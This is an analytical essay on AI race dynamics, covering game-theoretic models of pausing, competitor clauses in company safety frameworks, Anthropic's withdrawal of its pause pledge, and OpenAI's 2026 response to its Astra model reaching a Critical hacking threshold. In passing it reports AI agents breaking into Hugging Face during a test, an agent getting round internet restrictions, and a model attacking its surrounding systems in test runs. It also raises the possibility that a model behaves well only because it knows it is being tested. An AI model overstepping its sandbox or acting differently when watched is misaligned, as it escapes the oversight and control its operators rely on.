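In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms'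 profits. Until then, each firm earns

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. A firm gains from its own progress, loses from its rival's, and gains overall if both advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a follower races to catch up. The leader chooses when to stop, possibly after racing a little further, and then waits until either the follower or the safety threshold reaches it. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at speed g and the risk is zero.

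In this model, it can make sense for a leader to wait while its rival races, because the follower adds no risk as long as it stays behind the frontier, and once the two are level, a disaster would hurt both firms equally. The follower also has a reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower.

A profile is stable if neither firm could gain by departing from it. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, comparing growth rates shows which profile is stable. Profits grow at a rate of α − β if both firms race and g(α − β) if both pace, so the firms prefer racing if the hazard is below the difference, (1 − g)(α − β). A leader whose rival races regardless would give up (1 − g)α in growth by slowing to the speed of safety, so it will slow down, at least briefly, if the hazard is above that amount. If the hazard is between these two values, both racing and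 pacing are stable.

Suppose racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 60 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20 percent. The table shows the hazards as yearly chances of disaster once the frontier is above the threshold.

| Speed of safety, compared with racing | Pacing is not stable below | Racing is not stable above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% a year | 38% a year |
| 50% | 18% a year | 26% a year |
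| 80% | 8% a year | 11% a year |

If developing safely is half as fast as racing, these firms would keep racing until the annual chance of disaster reached 17 percent. Both would earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither would be forcing the other to race. The model leaves out people outside the firms, who would bear most of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they considered losses to society.

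In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but each races if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced immediately, but that is enough to make it race. The firms can also reach the better outcome if each promises to pace as long as both do and to race forever if either stops pacing.

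Even firms that would have paced from the beginning may not pace if they start late. A pause does not make existing models safer, so a firm far above the threshold would give up growth and still face the hazard until safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader in the pacing profile never stops. This is another reason to agree to pause before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

Secrecy makes pacing harder too. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, some time after building it. By racing in secret, a firm can build up a lead before the rival reacts. In the 50 percent row of the table, if firms also discount future profits at 50 percent a year, the paper's formula gives very different limits on this delay. With a 22 percent yearly chance of disaster, pacing survives a delay of up to about 26 months. With a 19 percent chance,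 only just above the lower cutoff, it survives about four. The paper suggests placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay. (In this version, risk also begins only at deployment, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.)

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and agree on the hazard. In reality, one company might put the yearly chance of disaster at 10 percent and another at 30. In the 50 percent row, the company with the lower estimate would rather race. The model also fixes the speed of safety research, whereas a real pause could free chips and researchers to work on it. It has only two firms, so no newcomer can overtake them while they wait. Because risk depends only on the frontier, it also leaves out the harm that a careless follower could do with a slightly weaker AI system.

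*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much a delay must reduce the hazard to be worth accepting, both for a company acting alone and under an industry-wide rule. Using the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing company would accept a month's delay only for a hazard cut of 8.3 percent a month, 33 times what a common rule would require. If the chance is 25 percent, the company would require 1.7 percent, 6.9 times the common rule's requirement. The common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 percent in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second. A company deciding alone would therefore reject many delays that would be worth accepting if every company had to accept them.

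### An older model in which information makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a less hopeful conclusion about what rivals should know. In its model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and decides once how careful to be, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus care wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

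If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a level of care equal to μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more rivals or more enmity. The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
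|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the chance of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know all the capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut its safety precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster more with two teams than with five if the teams know none of the capabilities or all of them. If each team knows only its own, the chance falls by 11 percentage points with either number of teams.

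Fudenberg and Koh find that openness makes pacing easier. Their result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' mainly because the firms in their model can respond to each other over time, so a firm that speeds up risks starting a race. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot punish anyone. If a company announces that its AI model has reached a trigger, it tells rivals how far ahead it is. Those rivals may slow down if they have promised to respond, but otherwise they may only learn how hard they need to race.

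### What company frameworks say about rivals

Companies have written exceptions for competition into their frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an October 2025 GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic's clause is part of the history of its pledge to pause.

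The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework let the company "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it required for its own models if another developer's model reached High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do this only if it did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Its first framework, in 2023, had no such clause.

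The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September, but the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still makes rivals' safeguards a factor in deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse. It says the added risk from Google's release "is likely low" if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It also allows weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends, for example if that security at least matches that of comparable models. For models that could speed up AI research, the framework allows the same security exception but does not list rivals' safeguards among the considerations for release.

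The trigger in Meta's February 2025 framework counted a model as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means Meta's model no longer meets the trigger once a competitor has released an equally dangerous one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test.

These clauses mostly let a developer relax its safeguards and do not mention pauses. But a developer usually pauses because its safeguards aren't ready, so if it can lower the standard for them, it may no longer need to pause.

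Williams and colleagues argue that to use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. All of this is hard to establish from outside. Anthropic could not tell whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and companies keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that wants to relax its standards also has a motive to overestimate the danger of the rival's model and underestimate the rival's safeguards. Outsiders may be unable to check the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April version, concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

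Whether relaxing a safeguard adds risk depends on who is trying to cause harm. If four companies each receive 1,000 dangerous requests and block 99 percent of them, 40 requests get through in total. If one company's filters weaken to 90 percent, the total rises to 130. If the other three then relax to 91 percent, still stricter than the first, it rises to 370. But determined attackers who try every company will find the weakest filter, and strict filters elsewhere do little to stop them. The companies' argument that matching a weaker competitor adds little risk therefore holds fairly well for these attackers, but poorly for people who use whichever chatbot they already have. It also fails for accidents, because a company that trains a model it can't control adds a new danger.

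### Whether a lone pause makes anyone safer

The best defence of a rival clause is that a careful developer may do harm by pausing alone, because a less careful one could take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this with a model of a leader and a follower. It tests slowing the leader by capping its risk or by making it use older models for its research. If the follower is ignored, the cap reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and using older models reduces it to 68 percent. If the follower keeps racing, the cap raises the worldwide chance from 80 percent to 97 percent, and using older models raises it to 87 percent. The follower can catch up with the leader at the highest capability, and it accounts for much more of the danger.

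But the same model supports a smaller slowdown. If the leader holds its research share at 2.5 percent, which still keeps it ahead, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. So the danger comes from pausing longer than the lead lasts. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival could stop for several months before the defence applied. A rival clause could reflect this by taking effect only when a less careful competitor is about to catch up. Karnofsky's short sample clause comes close to this, but a leader would need to use up its lead before relying on it.

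The defence also holds only if the company invoking it is more careful than its rivals, and most companies probably believe they are. If two developers each think the other is reckless, both can invoke their clauses in good faith, and neither pauses.

The objection to these clauses is that they let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A single defector might cause many companies to lower their safeguards at once, or companies might each accept small increases in risk that together add up to a large one. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

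OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow this decline, but it would not require the company to keep its original standard. The lowest standard would come from a developer that had no framework or that published its weights, since users can remove the safeguards from an open model. Open models have recently trailed the frontier by three to ten months. If a company can relax a safeguard whenever an equally capable model is available without it, the company could justify dropping most safeguards against misuse within about a year of introducing them.

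## Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic also makes allowances for rivals. These allowances replaced its September 2023 pledge to pause whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. The company weakened the pledge in stages and withdrew it in February 2026, before any model had forced a long pause.

### What the 2023 policy promised

The trigger was a set of warning tests for the next safety level, ASL-3. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as succeeding at half of a listed set of tasks. Testers had to count any ability that someone could bring out with extra work for less than 1 percent of the original training cost, since someone who stole the model could do that work too.

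Anthropic treated a pause as something that might well happen. If safety work fell behind, it would train a model that only just triggered the warning tests, then pause until the protections were ready. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might apply within a year or two. The pause would end once the company had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. For the higher levels, this could take a research breakthrough, because developers generally had no way to produce positive evidence that a model was safe. The pledge could therefore have required a pause with no foreseeable end.

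Under the policy, Anthropic would also measure a model's danger against what people could do with search engines and textbooks, deliberately leaving other companies' language models out of the comparison. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from those models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own, and that it excluded them to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as one caused by a reckless rogue state.

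Anthropic's pledge made no exception for rivals' behaviour, but changing the policy was much easier than meeting its terms. The board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. Anthropic had to publish any change before it took effect, with no minimum notice period.

### How the pledge weakened before 2026

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But if a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could now approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. These could include blocking some of the model's answers, switching users to a weaker model for certain subjects, or keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete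 its weights only if such measures failed, which it expected to happen rarely. It would still pause training of any equally capable or stronger model until ASL-3 security was in place.

This change was sensible in itself, since an isolated network might protect the weights as well as a hundred new controls would. But it made a pause less likely, and the two people who would have had to order a pause also judged whether the substitute was good enough.

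The same version removed early signs of self-replication as a trigger for ASL-3. A model that showed them would now only prompt more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that its original threshold for this ability was too low to call for ASL-3.

The largest change was in a footnote, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and its actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. These conditions are similar to those METR had proposed in 2023, but milder. The new footnote also reversed the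 2023 footnote, which had ruled out this same argument. In the change log for this version, Anthropic described the "most notable changes" at some length but did not mention this one.

Anthropic made the pledge conditional 16 months before withdrawing it. The company also scaled back its preparations for a pause. In its 2024 list of governance commitments, it dropped the promise to keep its finances ready for one and relied on written procedures and exercises instead. By version 3.1, in April 2026, the list no longer included the exercises either.

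Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and admitted to several small lapses. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had replaced some of the specified tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update. It deserves credit for reporting failures that no outsider could have found. The two lessons it drew were that the policy needed more flexibility and that Anthropic should track its own compliance better.

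Version 2.1, from March 2025, made the written requirements for the higher levels more demanding. Anthropic wrote that a model able to speed up AI development dramatically would need at least ASL-4 security, which meant protection against theft by states, but it never specified what ASL-4 required. ASL-3, the only higher level it defined, came into force with Claude Opus 4 that May.

The pledge was probably not about to force a pause when Anthropic withdrew it. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, the company would have needed only ASL-3 security, which it had, and a written case that the model would not pursue harmful aims. The next threshold, dramatic acceleration of AI development, required ASL-4. When Anthropic published the rewrite, it said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

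### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic divided its old commitments into measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and more ambitious measures it recommends to the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | 2023 (version 1.0) | 2025 (version 2.2) | 2026 (versions 3.1 to 3.4) |
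|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause scaling or delay release whenever "our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" | Try temporary measures, but "pause training" of equal or stronger models until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay "as needed" in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise "strongly consider pausing" |
| Security | ASL-3 to stop most non-state thieves and make theft expensive for states; higher levels to follow | ASL-3 as before, with more insiders excluded; ASL-4 against states, not yet specified | Keep ASL-3 protections or better; security against states becomes a recommendation to the industry |
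| Competitors | Their dangerous models are no excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them | Firm promises to delay apply only when rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful |

The difference is clearest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, including users backed by powerful states and malicious insiders as senior as the chief executive. The developer should also argue that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, examine the model's behaviour, improve its test attacks on its own safeguards, and publish its findings. It could do all of this, conclude that it had not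 met its own recommendation, and still continue.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, assessing the remaining danger and whether the benefits justify it. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and relies partly on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If rivals' behaviour is a major part of the justification, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. That gives the Trust more power than it had in 2023, when the company only had to consult it about amendments.

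### The conditions that still require a delay

The remaining part of the promise to pause is in an appendix on competitors. In that appendix, "highly capable" describes a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
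| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

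Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, its nearest rival is six months behind, and a strong safety argument would take ten months to produce. The 2023 policy would have required a ten-month pause. Under the appendix, Anthropic would wait while it had a significant lead. If it thought a two-month lead was no longer significant, it could resume after four months, with six months of safety work unfinished. This follows the best argument for rival clauses, that a careful leader should use up its lead but not let a rival overtake it. But Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant". If it considered six months "soon", the promise would not apply in this example.

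The appendix's promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies, and will have to use its judgement. Under its 2025 rule on dangerous capabilities, by contrast, doubt counted against Anthropic.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. In April 2026 it added a statement that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but the policy no longer contains a term that would oblige it to.

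### Later changes to the trigger

The conditions apply only to highly capable models, so the definition of that term determines when they begin. Anthropic has revised the definition twice. Under version 3.1, a model qualified if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI was progressing, plausibly because of automated research, at double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Double meant two years' progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

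Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, settled a case that this wording had left unclear. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, and other sources of progress slow so that it would now grow only threefold without AI's help, but AI-assisted research keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the overall rate hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue and the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a reasonable account of the danger Anthropic has in mind, but the decision also means that AI could be responsible for half the pace of progress without bringing the promises in the appendix into force.

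Version 3.2, in April, added some oversight by allowing the Trust to request an outside review of a risk report and requiring it to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 slightly reduced oversight by requiring Anthropic to show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive.

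### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said it had originally hoped to apply safeguards to its own models as they crossed each threshold, then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It hoped that by the time its models reached the levels no company could handle alone, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

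The thresholds turned out to be too ambiguous for this. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such trials finished.

Governments had also moved slowly, and policymakers in Washington cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. The higher levels might have required protections that Anthropic could not build by itself. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which grades the security of model weights and considers its top grade, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought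 this would go against the policy's purpose.

The last reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping model training would not have helped anyone, and that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

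These reasons are not equally strong. Ambiguous tests did not stop the policy from working in 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out danger. But the ambiguity weakened the company's case for asking others to follow and made a very costly response harder to justify. The RAND example somewhat overstates the difficulty, since Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, one grade lower, for AI that automates research. However, the 2025 policy had left the requirement open, and defending against states is hard at either grade.

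The point about rivals is the least surprising. Anthropic had already considered a race to the bottom in 2023 and had promised not to use other companies' models as an excuse. In 2026 it acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected keeping it to be too burdensome, which is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

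Government action was disappointingly slow, and the pledge had depended on faster action without stating that condition. Anthropic could have written the condition into the first policy, for example by promising to pause for a fixed period while it asked governments to act. That promise would have been weaker, but Anthropic might have been able to keep it. The political judgement was also soon out of date. By June 2026 Amodei thought policymakers had become unusually open to acting on AI, yet the revision a month later restored none of the pledge.

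### Defenders and critics

Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the rewrite, partly because the political support needed for a costly pause had not appeared. His first aim for such promises had been to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and the new safety roadmap keeps that aim. Anthropic uses the roadmap to publish goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grades its own progress in public. It calls these goals nonbinding but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to reach them. By April it had reported achieving two, including launching its security research projects.

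GovAI noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections, and had added roadmaps, risk reports and outside review. Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 measures for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. But it must commission an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In February the company said that none of its models yet required a review. GovAI's assessment is reassuring about current models, but the pause pledge was mainly about future ones.

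Removing the pause also gives Anthropic less reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold, which may be the best argument for the rewrite. Some of that incentive remains, because Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model can automate AI research. Finding that it can may lead to a compulsory outside review, and to a delay if Anthropic is ahead.

Critics objected more to what the company's supporters had said about the old terms than to the new terms themselves. Some recalled being told that the policy tied Anthropic "to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he could not later steer towards the Sirens. That was never accurate, because the board could always release the company from its commitments. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic or opposed stricter regulation because of that assurance would have been misled about how much protection the policy gave.

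They also asked why anyone should believe the company's next pledge. Anthropic can answer that it has chosen promises it expects to keep, and that it announced the change openly instead of quietly breaking the old pledge. The new promises are more believable mainly because they commit the company to less. The withdrawal also gave outsiders some evidence of what happens when a company abandons such a pledge. Investors evidently did not punish Anthropic much, since it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion three months later. It may have lost trust among staff and safety researchers, but that is harder to measure.

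### What Anthropic would do if others paused

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a collective option to slow or pause AI development, which fits its argument that the problem was acting alone. But the policy it revised the following month contains no promise to pause if others do, and the company's obligations depend on when its competitors stop.

If other developers stopped before building highly capable models, and Anthropic could verify this, it would have clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one. Anthropic could keep improving its own models until it was about to build a highly capable one. It would then count as being in the lead, and would have to delay until it had a strong safety argument or lost that lead.

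If several companies already had highly capable models and none could show that its models were safe, none of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply. Anthropic would not be in the lead, and its competitors would not have the safety arguments that oblige it to match them. Yet this is when a joint pause would be most valuable. Anthropic could cover this case by also promising to pause if all competitors at the same level verifiably did so. It would not fall behind them by pausing, so its stated reason for withdrawing the old pledge would not apply to the new one.

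### What the early promise achieved

The pledge had useful effects while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with the filters it built to meet the ASL-3 standard, and the timing supports this, because the company was working on them before it knew whether any model would need them. Anthropic also says that the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and that the same principles informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. This wider influence is harder to credit to one company, because METR was promoting the idea at the same time and Anthropic had drawn on METR's work. Other developers and legislators mostly copied the practice of publishing thresholds and safeguards, with much weaker obligations to stop.

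Anthropic's own list of the policy's successes does not include a pause. The company kept the commitments that it had already carried out with what it considered a reasonable burden, or that it could meet by publishing information. It dropped those that would have required it to stop at an unknown date, for an unknown time, while others continued. Signing early did not make these easier to keep, because Anthropic could revise them alone and did little of the preparation that might have made them less burdensome.

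In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models, and to keep its finances ready for a pause. Things might have turned out better if it had kept both promises and also specified the ASL-4 protections. It would then have known by 2025 roughly how long the protections would take to build and how much of the work needed government help, and it could have asked for that help and said when it was needed. Instead, in 2026 it faced requirements that it had never written down and thought it might be unable to meet alone.

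## OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge before any model had triggered it. OpenAI kept a similar pledge in force, and in the summer of 2026 it found that one of its models had reached its "Critical" threshold.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Safeguards are adequate when they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions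 of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

A model can reach Critical for hacking in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critical reader thought this threshold sounded extremely high and worried that models might give human hackers an enormous boost long before they automated the work.

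The promised response is a single line saying that OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this line requires OpenAI to write the standards before it continues, but not to meet them. The separate requirement for adequate safeguards during development partly fills this gap. OpenAI also did not say whether "further development" meant work on that one model or on anything as capable. The 2023 version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, was firmer because it required OpenAI to bring a model's risk below Critical before developing it further.

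In its 2025 revision of the framework, OpenAI described safeguards in detail only for the High level. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so the halt was a stopgap in case a model got there first. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership gives advice, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions. A board committee can review these decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The revision also gave lower priority to safety drills, which OpenAI wanted to replace with continuous attacks on its own safeguards.

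### Astra reaches the threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical hacking ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was bringing in stricter security, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the weights. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Other work on Astra continued, with automated monitors reading the model's reasoning and alerting staff who could interrupt it.

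Eleven days later, a "significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Monitoring the models took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running them.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of attacks that exploit known flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws that it discovered while doing so. In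 tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a well-defended operating system to gain administrator privileges.

In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging unless Astra recognised that it was being tested.

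The rollout began with a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning. OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards could mistakenly block ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

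### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. After 7 August it continued the work that met its new requirements. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model, four days before it declared Astra Critical. *Path to Astra* does not mention the promise to halt development or explain why the promise did not apply.

OpenAI could defend itself on timing. It had tied the halt to a model reaching Critical, and it did not find that one had until 1 September. By then it had new security requirements and had said that safeguards at this level must keep malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws or attacking well-defended targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. If that counts as specifying a standard, OpenAI already had one when a model met the trigger, and had no reason to halt.

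But this defence would let a company avoid almost any halt. It could keep developing a model while it studied the test results and wrote the standards, then announce the results and standards together. OpenAI spent 25 days in this position. Anthropic's 2025 rule, which counted doubt against the company, would have closed this gap. OpenAI had no such rule, although it had written that models forecast to reach Critical should be treated "with extreme caution".

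The published standards for Critical also lack detail. For the High level, the framework lists dozens of possible safeguards, ways of testing them and security practices. For Critical, OpenAI published general aims, a description of its measures and some test results, but no scores that a model or its safeguards had to reach. It may have had fuller standards internally. OpenAI had expected to update the framework but had not done so, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way.

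OpenAI therefore reinterpreted its promise to halt development until it had suitable standards, and halted only the work that fell short of standards it was still writing. There was a good reason for this, since a complete halt would also have stopped the training that made Astra more likely to respect its limits. OpenAI could have given this reason and amended the promise openly, but it did not, so readers have to compare the two documents to find the difference.

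The threshold still had some effect. OpenAI warned the public within a day of concluding that the danger was possible, tightened its security and restricted the release. As Anthropic did under ASL-3 in 2025, OpenAI added safeguards and kept its product.

### The other pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed work at other times in 2026. The table includes the partial halt on Astra for comparison.

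| What stopped | Length | What led to it | Was there a written trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in | No, managers decided after the incident |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | The break-in and the early results on Astra | Partly |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security requirements | From 7 August until each job met them | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes, but OpenAI narrowed the response |
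| Anthropic: riskier training environments and external hacking evaluations | Several weeks in the summer | It followed break-ins by Anthropic's models | No term in its policy required it |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | An agent got round internet restrictions | No, though a safety case had failed |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported | Poor results in internal safety tests | Unclear |
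| Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | A wish for higher safety standards | No, and no particular incident |

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running frontier models on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. That summer, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, on its latest models for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. OpenAI wrote in its August post that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

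Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". In a forum discussion of the statement, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, one reader pointed out that the company was apparently pausing only some of its training, and for just two weeks. Even so, Anthropic had argued in February that it could not commit to taking its most ambitious safety measures alone, and six months later OpenAI, its main competitor, was doing some of what Anthropic had said would be hard.

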